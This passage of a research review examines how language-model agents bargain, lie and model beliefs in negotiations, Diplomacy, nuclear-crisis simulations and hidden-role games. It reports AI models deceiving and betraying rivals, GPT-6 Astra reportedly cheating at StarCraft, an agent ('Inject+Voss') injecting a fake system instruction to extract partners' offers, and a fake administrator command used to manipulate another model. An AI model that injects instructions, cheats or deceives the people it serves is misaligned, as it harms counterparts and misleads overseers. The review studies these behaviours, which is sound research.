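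The result with the form suggests that agents plan poorly over many turns. If they had only forgotten to ask for something in return, or been too polite to ask, a form with a space for the demand should have helped. The form is less useful to an agent that can write a sensible trade but cannot keep pursuing it after the other side replies. The strong link to opening prices also suggests that agents adjust the last price offered instead of working toward a whole package. However, the researchers gave the form to both sides, so each agent's new demands conflicted with the other's. Giving it to only one side would show whether it helps the agent that uses it.

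Poor planning can't explain every such failure, because beating an opponent that always plays rock takes no planning. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two language models in sealed-bid auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever anyone else does. This requires neither planning nor a model of the other players. One model did it in all 30 trials. The other usually bid close to the right amount but bid exactly that amount only once in 30.

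In the car negotiations, planning seems to best explain why so few good trades emerged, and accommodation seems to best explain why sellers bore most of the cost. The experiment cannot properly separate the two explanations because it did not vary the models' training or their ability to plan.

### Fifteen thousand price negotiations

Larger studies have tested which agents bargain best. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models haggle over the price of products from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In 400 of the listings, the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both. Yale publicized an analysis of this size in December 2026 and described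 the models as leading ones, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), though the five in the paper were by then more than a year old.

The table gives the average share of the possible gain that each model captured in those 400 listings, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
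| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 used this advantage most, opening at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the others. It then came down quickly, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round, and still closed 95.6% of its possible sales. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and ended its negotiations soonest. It got the worst prices and reached the fewest deals.

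Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's selling as price discrimination, in which a seller uses a series of offers to discover how much each buyer will pay. o3 took 88.4% of the gain against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 67.7% against a copy of itself. The difference may reflect adaptation to the partner, but a seller following a fixed rule can also charge some buyers more than others without forming any view of them. Suppose a seller with a minimum of $100 opens at $304 and cuts its margin above that minimum by 55% with each new offer. Its next prices are $192, $141 and $119. A buyer that accepts anything below $200 pays $192, while one that holds out for less than $150 pays $141.

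Good bargaining probably takes more than following a fixed rule. In TERMS-Bench, the strongest models captured far more of the gain than a program that conceded at a fixed rate. Bergemann and colleagues link success to a bold opening, well-judged concessions and patience, but they did not measure what their models believed about the other side's limit. With only five models, it is also hard to tell which of these traits mattered most. The researchers had recommended some of these tactics in every model's instructions, so the differences partly reflect how well each model followed advice.

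Some agents failed to act even on what they knew about themselves. In the 200 listings where no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time, even though both had their own minimum price in their instructions. When o3 was the seller in these listings, it never sold at a loss.

The same researchers also trained two smaller Qwen3 models, and the results support the idea that training can make an agent more or less accommodating. Training the models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations with itself roughly doubled their share of the gain, but they reached fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then brought the deal rate back up but reduced their share. The researchers trace this to a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

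### A competition between prompts

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues at MIT invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents, which all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over leases, job offers and the sale of a chair. The later journal version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

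GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but got less from each one than colder agents did. Warmer agents still earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations. Dominant agents got more for themselves from each deal but created less total value for the two sides. One ruthless agent, "The Art of the Deal", did poorly because its partners kept walking away.

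Vaccaro and colleagues define warmth partly as showing understanding of the other side's needs, so a high warmth rating may reflect attention to the partner as well as friendliness. But an agent can express understanding without having any, and the ratings describe the agents' prompts, so they don't measure what the agents worked out about the other side. One agent, "Therapist 2.0", was prompted to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned by listening to get more value from the deal. It did well on every measure of value.

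The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned through five topics before it began negotiating: its role and goals, the value of each item, acceptable prices, the other party's likely priorities, and its strategy. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. The researchers did not test NegoMate without the step on the other party's priorities, so its success could have come from any of the other four.

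Another entry gives clearer evidence that knowing about a partner can help an agent. "Inject+Voss" sent its partners a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and assured them that it would not see the answer. Whenever a partner later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" No other agent claimed more value than Inject+Voss, although its partners rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

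Inject+Voss succeeded with private information where the informed car sellers failed, probably because a person had already decided how the agent should use it. Its task was also easier, because an agent that knows its partner's best offer knows what to hold out for, while an agent given a list of priorities over ten terms still has to find a good exchange. Inject+Voss got its information by tricking the other program, so its success is weak evidence about whether it could have inferred the same thing from ordinary offers.

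### Agents that trade for real people

For Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models interviewed employees in San Francisco in December 2025 and then traded the employees' belongings for a week. Agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. On average, agents running on Opus, the stronger of two models, sold items for $2.68 more than those running on Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, which was a little over $20. Employees with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

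In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents swapped the books on an open trading floor. Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that an agent's results depended more on its model than on its instructions. The MIT competition could not show this, because all its agents used the same model. Neither trial shows whether stronger models win by understanding their partners better or by bargaining harder.

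The book agents traded well, but they often knew too little about the people they represented. Each agent had learned about its owner's taste from a chat of about five minutes. Anthropic compared the agents' rankings of ten books with the owners' own and found that they agreed on 61% of pairs of books, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mainly to this missing information rather than to how the agents traded.

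## Lies and stated beliefs when language models play Diplomacy

An agent that knows what another player expects can use that knowledge to deceive them. Language models have many chances to do this in Diplomacy, and they often leave a fuller record than human players do because many of them write private notes about their plans and the other players. Researchers can measure lying by comparing these notes with the models' messages and orders, or by using either of two methods developed for games between people. The same message can count as a lie under one method but not another.

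### Asking the players

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 messages from 12 games with 84 players. Each game lasted more than a month. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they suspected one. Senders labeled 842 messages (4.9%) as lies.

These labels show what the sender intended. In one exchange, Russia told Turkey that it would move a unit from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support. Turkey agreed, but Russia had marked its message as a lie. Without that label, a researcher who saw the unit go elsewhere could not tell whether Russia had lied or changed its mind.

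Labels also reveal lies that have nothing to do with orders. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the 842 lies by type and found that only 286 were about moves. Some of the others were false excuses or feigned loyalty, and more than half fit none of their categories.

As in the games with CICERO, a label misses promises that a player made sincerely and later broke. It also depends on what each player considers a lie; players labeled as lies 24 messages in which they had withheld information, which many people wouldn't call lying. Labels are even less reliable when they come from language models, because a model generates its label like any other text and may be guessing from the conversation what it meant, whereas people can usually remember.

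### Asking who would gain

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to detect lies by looking for proposals that are too good to be true, rather than by asking anyone. Their program, CTRL-D, translates a message into the orders it proposes, then uses CICERO's value network to estimate how well each side would do if they kept or broke the agreement.

Suppose France offers to support an English fleet from the North Sea into Belgium. The outcomes might have these values, as shares of the final score (the numbers are invented):

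| England's order | France's order | Value to England | Value to France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move to Belgium | Support the move | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Stay in the North Sea | Support the move | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Move to Belgium | Attack Belgium | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Stay in the North Sea | Attack Belgium | 0.13 | 0.16 |

CTRL-D calculates three numbers from such values. The "bait" is England's gain from accepting if France keeps its word (0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05). The "switch" is England's loss if it accepts and France betrays it (0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12). The "edge" is France's gain from England's acceptance if France breaks its word (0.22 − 0.16 = 0.06). All three are positive, so the offer is tempting for England but dangerous to believe, and France would benefit from breaking it.

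A small neural network uses these numbers and the message's wording to classify the message as a lie or not. The researchers trained it on part of Peskov and colleagues' collection and tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, so its precision (the share of flagged messages that were lies) was 0.950. It missed the other 61 lies, so its recall (the share of all lies that it flagged) was 0.238.

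For comparison, the researchers asked a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to judge the same messages. It caught 55% of the lies, but only by flagging almost half of all messages. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies (its precision), compared with 8% for flagging messages at random.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal, so the program had no orders to evaluate. Correcting the translations of the other 20 by hand raised recall only to 0.300. CTRL-D could therefore help warn a player about a suspicious offer, but a count of the messages it flags would greatly understate how often people lie.

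The method also measures a player's incentive to break a promise rather than the intention to break it. CTRL-D's one false alarm was a German promise not to interfere with a Russian attack on Galicia. Germany could have gained by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. On a much larger collection of games from Meta, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of its verdicts. The reviewers compared promises with orders, so some messages they confirmed as lies may have been sincere promises that the sender later broke.

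### Comparing messages with notes and orders

The third method compares what a player says with what it does. Software can do this for thousands of messages, but it has to identify exactly what each player promised. In one of the games between people and CICERO that Wongkamjan and colleagues studied, Italy agreed to do something only if an attack dislodged a unit from Serbia. Their program missed the condition, treated the message as a promise to move to Serbia, and recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not go there.

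Private notes can help to show whether a player meant to keep a promise. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Three models played six kinds of game for ten rounds each. Two of the games were El Farol, in which players decide whether to visit a bar that is only pleasant if few others go, and Diners, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order something expensive. In these two games, when GPT-5.2 or Llama 4 Maverick did not do what it had announced, its private plan already included the deviation in more than 96% of cases.

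Suppose France promises to support England in the position above. If the players label their messages honestly and write down their real plans, the methods give these results:

| What France did | Sender's label | Value model | Orders alone | Notes and orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned to attack, and attacked | Lie | Suspicious | Broken | Insincere and broken |
| Meant the promise, then attacked | Truth | Suspicious | Broken | Sincere but broken |
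| Planned to attack, then gave support | Lie | Suspicious | Kept | Insincere but kept |
| Meant the promise, and gave support | Truth | Suspicious | Kept | Sincere and kept |

Only the combination of notes and orders distinguishes all four cases, but that depends on whether a model's notes reflect its real plans.

### A harness for any language model

Duffy and colleagues built a harness to study how ordinary language models play Diplomacy. The harness is software that turns the board into text and the model's replies into orders. For each unit, the text lists every legal order, the neighboring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centers the model could capture. Each model keeps a private diary and, after each round of messages, rates its relationship with every other power from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally).

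In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of messages, and games ended by 1925. A model earned one point for each year it survived and one for each supply center it held at the end. A winner also earned a point for every year left until 1925.

Larger models generally scored higher, and the 24-billion-parameter models scored lowest. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Keeping the opponents and France's starting position the same made the scores easier to compare, but the results may not hold for other powers or against stronger opponents.

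OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 had the two highest scores. The other players rated their relationships with o3 much more favorably, even though it usually built up a large military. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its friends, so they had both models play again without communication. o3 then beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points when players could talk (p = 0.79). If the two models were equally good, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 2% and 79% of the time, respectively.

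The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. o3's lead was 2.45 points smaller when the models could talk, but the standard error of that change, estimated roughly from the two p-values, is nearly 3 points, so the change could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, talking may have helped Kimi-K2 rather than restrained o3. The researchers could check this by counting how often o3 passed up a profitable attack on a power it rated as a friend.

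The ratings are a simple kind of stated belief, but they are weak evidence of what a model expects. A model could call Germany a friend because Germany has been polite, because it expects German support or because it wants an ally. If a model expects an attack from every power it calls an enemy and from none it calls an ally, its ratings have some predictive value, but they still don't show what it thinks those powers believe.

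### Which promises the models kept

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models broke promises when playing as France, using eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types, and a second copy checked whether France's next orders kept them. The four types were defense (mainly agreements not to attack each other), neutrality (agreements not to interfere), offense (plans for a joint attack) and support (offers to support another power's units).

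| Model | Defense promises broken | Neutrality | Offense | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, at 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the largest, at 51.2%. Part of this gap comes from the kinds of promises they made. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 but still broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 40% overall.

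All four models broke offense and support promises most often. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that the models understand the strategic downsides of promises, because they keep those that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom. But mistakes in writing orders could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality without writing any particular order, but to keep a promise of support it must write a correct order for the right unit. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that meant to help but wrote an invalid order would look as if it had chosen to break its promise.

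To separate the two, the researchers could use a value network like the one in CTRL-D to check whether models broke promises more often when they stood to gain. They could also read the models' private diaries for plans to break a promise.

The judges are another source of error. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so they could share the same mistakes. The rates also can't be compared with the roughly 1% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found in the games with CICERO, because that figure is a share of all messages, not of promises.

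### Lying to win over an enemy

Playing full games is an inefficient way to test one change, because many other things also affect the result. Duffy and colleagues therefore developed Critical State Analysis, which replays a single moment many times under different conditions. It uses about one-eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games.

One experiment started from a game position in 1920 in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey was told to improve these relationships by a particular method, such as reasoning, apologizing, lying or appealing to fairness. Three models took turns playing Turkey, with 20 trials per method, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

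Lies worked 11% of the time. Lies and apologies worked clearly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had little effect. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini almost never succeeded without the fake command.

These results show that Mistral-Small is easy to manipulate. They do not show that the other models tend to lie, because the researchers told them to lie. The successful liars could have copied what people say in such situations without understanding what Mistral-Small believed. The experiment also measured ratings after a single round of talks, so a power that stopped calling Turkey an enemy might still have attacked it.

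Instructions that didn't mention lying also changed how models played. With prompts that strongly encouraged attacks, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three with the original prompts. A model's rate of broken promises could change as much, so comparisons between models are fair only if the models receive the same instructions.

### How models' messages differ from people's

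*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares the tactics that people and models use in their messages. A language model, Qwen3-8B, labeled the messages for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts.

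In human games, players who used these tactics more tended to gain more supply centers. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations do not show that any tactic causes success, because people who wrote more also used more of every tactic, and players in strong positions may have more to discuss.

The researchers then took 1,000 moments from human games and asked three small models to write the next message. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three differed from people in how they expressed personal thoughts and reassured their partners. Training the models on 18,420 messages from successful human play narrowed the differences, but Li and colleagues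 did not test whether this training helped the models win.

Lying is not one of the eight tactics, so a model could match people on all of them and still be much more or less honest than they are. A message that reassures England counts the same whether France plans to help England or attack it. The study is therefore better evidence of whether models sound like people than of whether they understand people.

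### Skill and lying in 2025 and 2026

Duffy's project first attracted attention in June 2025, when the media company Every broadcast games between 18 language models. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the most successful models lied to and betrayed the others. o3 schemed and manipulated its rivals, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes dozens of games, some of which lasted 36 hours. These accounts are useful examples, but they do not establish how often each model lied.

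The published results may be out of date. In September 2026, a user called "sensho" posted a chart on X in which models that were better at Diplomacy also lied more, except for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest player on the chart but lied little. The chart should carry less weight than the published experiments because it comes from a social media post and its lie rates are hard to interpret without knowing how the lies were counted.

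If the chart is right, a model can play Diplomacy well without lying much. GPT-6 Astra may win mainly through tactics, as CICERO did, and so rarely need to lie. It may also mislead players by leaving things out, which a count of false statements would not include. Or OpenAI's training may have made its newer models more honest, even in games. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need GPT-6 Astra's messages and private notes from positions where a lie would have helped.

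The link between skill and lying in the other models does not show that lying helps them either. More capable models may make more specific promises, and broken promises are easier to detect when they are specific.

### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) made models write down their predictions, which Diplomacy players usually keep to themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival, predicted the rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal did not have to match the action, and both sides acted simultaneously.

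The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each one a score that the models did not see, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The forecast error was the difference between the scores of the action a model predicted and the action its rival chose. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals' aggression.

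An average error of 85 points is small on this scale, but it's unclear how much insight it required. Rivals that repeat their actions are easy to predict, so a program that always forecast the rival's last action might also do well. Even a model that beat this program might only be better at policy prediction.

The models' signals matched their actions about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 were consistent on 72% to 75% of turns and Gemini on 50%. At low levels of conflict, Claude's signals and actions matched 84% of the time, but at higher levels its actions were usually more aggressive than its signals. Rivals rated Claude and GPT-5.2 highly credible about equally often, so their ratings did not reflect Claude's lower reliability at higher levels of conflict.

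The models also considered how their rivals saw them. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), Claude wrote before one sudden escalation, "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses", and added that escalating would exploit this mistaken expectation. Claude thus stated a second-order belief as a reason for its action.

GPT-5.2's best-known surprise is less clearly a case of deception. It had shown restraint for most of a game against Gemini, then ordered an expanded nuclear campaign on turn 19, shortly before the deadline. A random accident built into the simulation turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, but that mistake alone does not show that GPT-5.2 set out to mislead it. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, but the reasoning he quotes is about lost territory and the lack of time, not about what Gemini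 expected. GPT-5.2's signal on that turn also matched the action it chose.

Deadlines made the models' beliefs about each other much less useful. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Claude had relied on GPT-5.2's past behavior when it should have considered the incentives of a player about to lose. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

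GPT-5.2 also misread Claude. When Claude escalated further than it had signaled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to a loss of control, although Claude's notes suggest a deliberate strategy. Payne calls this projection, arguing that GPT-5.2 valued consistency and assumed that others did too. But GPT-5.2 could not see Claude's notes, and a rival that keeps going further than it announced may have lost control.

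### Games that require lying

Diplomacy players can choose not to lie, but in hidden-role games such as Blood on the Clocktower, one team usually has to lie. The evil players know one another, while the good players try to find and execute the evil team's leader, the Demon. Dwarkesh Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the best player, rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning 92% of their games.

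In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the Demon and pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. One of the Demon's teammates privately suggested that the Demon accuse him, since he was expendable. The good team executed him, and the Undertaker, a good player, then learned that he had been evil. The good team concluded that the Demon was an honest Investigator and trusted it until the Demon won.

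This scheme is better evidence of belief modeling than a simple false promise, because the evil players had to anticipate what the Undertaker would learn and what the others would conclude from it. The most damaging message was a true accusation, so a program that checks each statement against the facts would not flag it. But one game does not show how often such schemes work, and both evil players were copies of the same model, which may have made it easier for them to agree on a plan.

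GPT-6 Astra's success also helps interpret the September chart. If the model lies little in Diplomacy, that's probably not because it is bad at lying. But every model played on both teams, so the overall rating combines skill at lying with skill at catching liars.

Google runs a similar competition with the game Werewolf. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes how its Gemini 3 models noticed when players' votes contradicted their public claims and used this to win over teammates. Much like the software that looks for broken promises, a player can spot such a contradiction by comparing words with actions, without working out what the liar believes.

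### What private notes can show

Payne designed his simulation partly to find out whether the models' stated reasons guide their decisions "or merely accompany them". A model could write about trust and betrayal because such passages are common in stories about diplomacy, then choose its action in some other way.

The evidence that notes reveal intentions is fairly good. In *When Agents Lie*, most departures from public announcements were already in the private plans, which would be unlikely if the plans were unrelated to the actions. However, this figure covers only broken announcements, so it does not show how often a model planned to break its word and then kept it. If that happened often, a hostile plan would be a poor predictor of betrayal, even though nearly every betrayal followed one.

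Notes are weaker evidence of beliefs. In another game with a deadline, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real attack. It still predicted only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 went much further. Gemini may have considered the danger and judged it unlikely, or it may have written the warning without taking it into account. GPT-5.2 accurately wrote that it was aware of the situation but was not correcting its behavior, and then went on as before.

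Payne writes that the models produced such assessments unprompted, but his instructions required them to reason about their rival's intentions and credibility on every turn. The assessments therefore don't show that the models would have reasoned this way without being told to. Their content is more informative. Claude's remark about its rival's expectations identifies a particular mistake and an action that would exploit it, which is stronger evidence than a general statement that the rival seems dangerous.

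Researchers could test whether a model's notes affect its play by changing them. Suppose a model playing France has written, "England trusts me and will leave the Channel open." With a method like Critical State Analysis, they could replay that moment 50 times with the original note and 50 times with the note changed to "England suspects me and will block the Channel." Everything else would stay the same, including France's plan and all the messages. If the model uses the belief in its notes, it should attack less often in the second version or try harder to reassure England. If its messages and orders stay the same, the note probably didn't influence them.

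They would also need a third version with an unimportant change, since rewording a prompt can affect a model's behavior in arbitrary ways. These replays are cheap. Duffy and colleagues estimate that 120 runs cost less than $10, although the strongest models would cost more.

If the model's behavior changed in the right way, this test would show that the model can use a belief once someone has written it down. The test would not show that the model had worked out the belief correctly, or that it would consider England's beliefs without being asked to keep notes.

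### What a lie in a game shows about an assistant

The company Every created AI Diplomacy partly to see whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word when competing. But developers train assistants to be honest with the people they help, so a model that breaks a promise to a rival in a game that allows lying has not necessarily failed to be honest in the way it was trained to be.

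Models' conduct also varies a lot between games. Claude often preferred peace to victory in Every's games, but Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in those games, regularly went further than it had publicly signaled in Payne's crises. GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied little in Diplomacy and excelled at a game that rewards lying. It also cheated when it was falling behind in a StarCraft contest between AI-written programs, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). Cheating is arguably more worrying than lying in Diplomacy, because it breaks the game's rules. A low rate of lies in one game is therefore weak evidence that a model will be honest elsewhere.

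Games are better at showing what models can do than what they would do outside a game. A model that can keep a false story consistent through days of questioning, as in Clocktower, could use the same skill against its users. Google presents its Werewolf competition as a way to study this skill without the risks of real-world use.

One way to study that question would be to have the model play France for a user who cannot see its messages and who asks after each turn what it has promised and whether it kept those promises. A model that deceives England but tells its user so is acting like a tough human negotiator. If it instead tells its user that it dealt fairly with England, it is deceiving the person it is supposed to help, which the rules of Diplomacy do not excuse.
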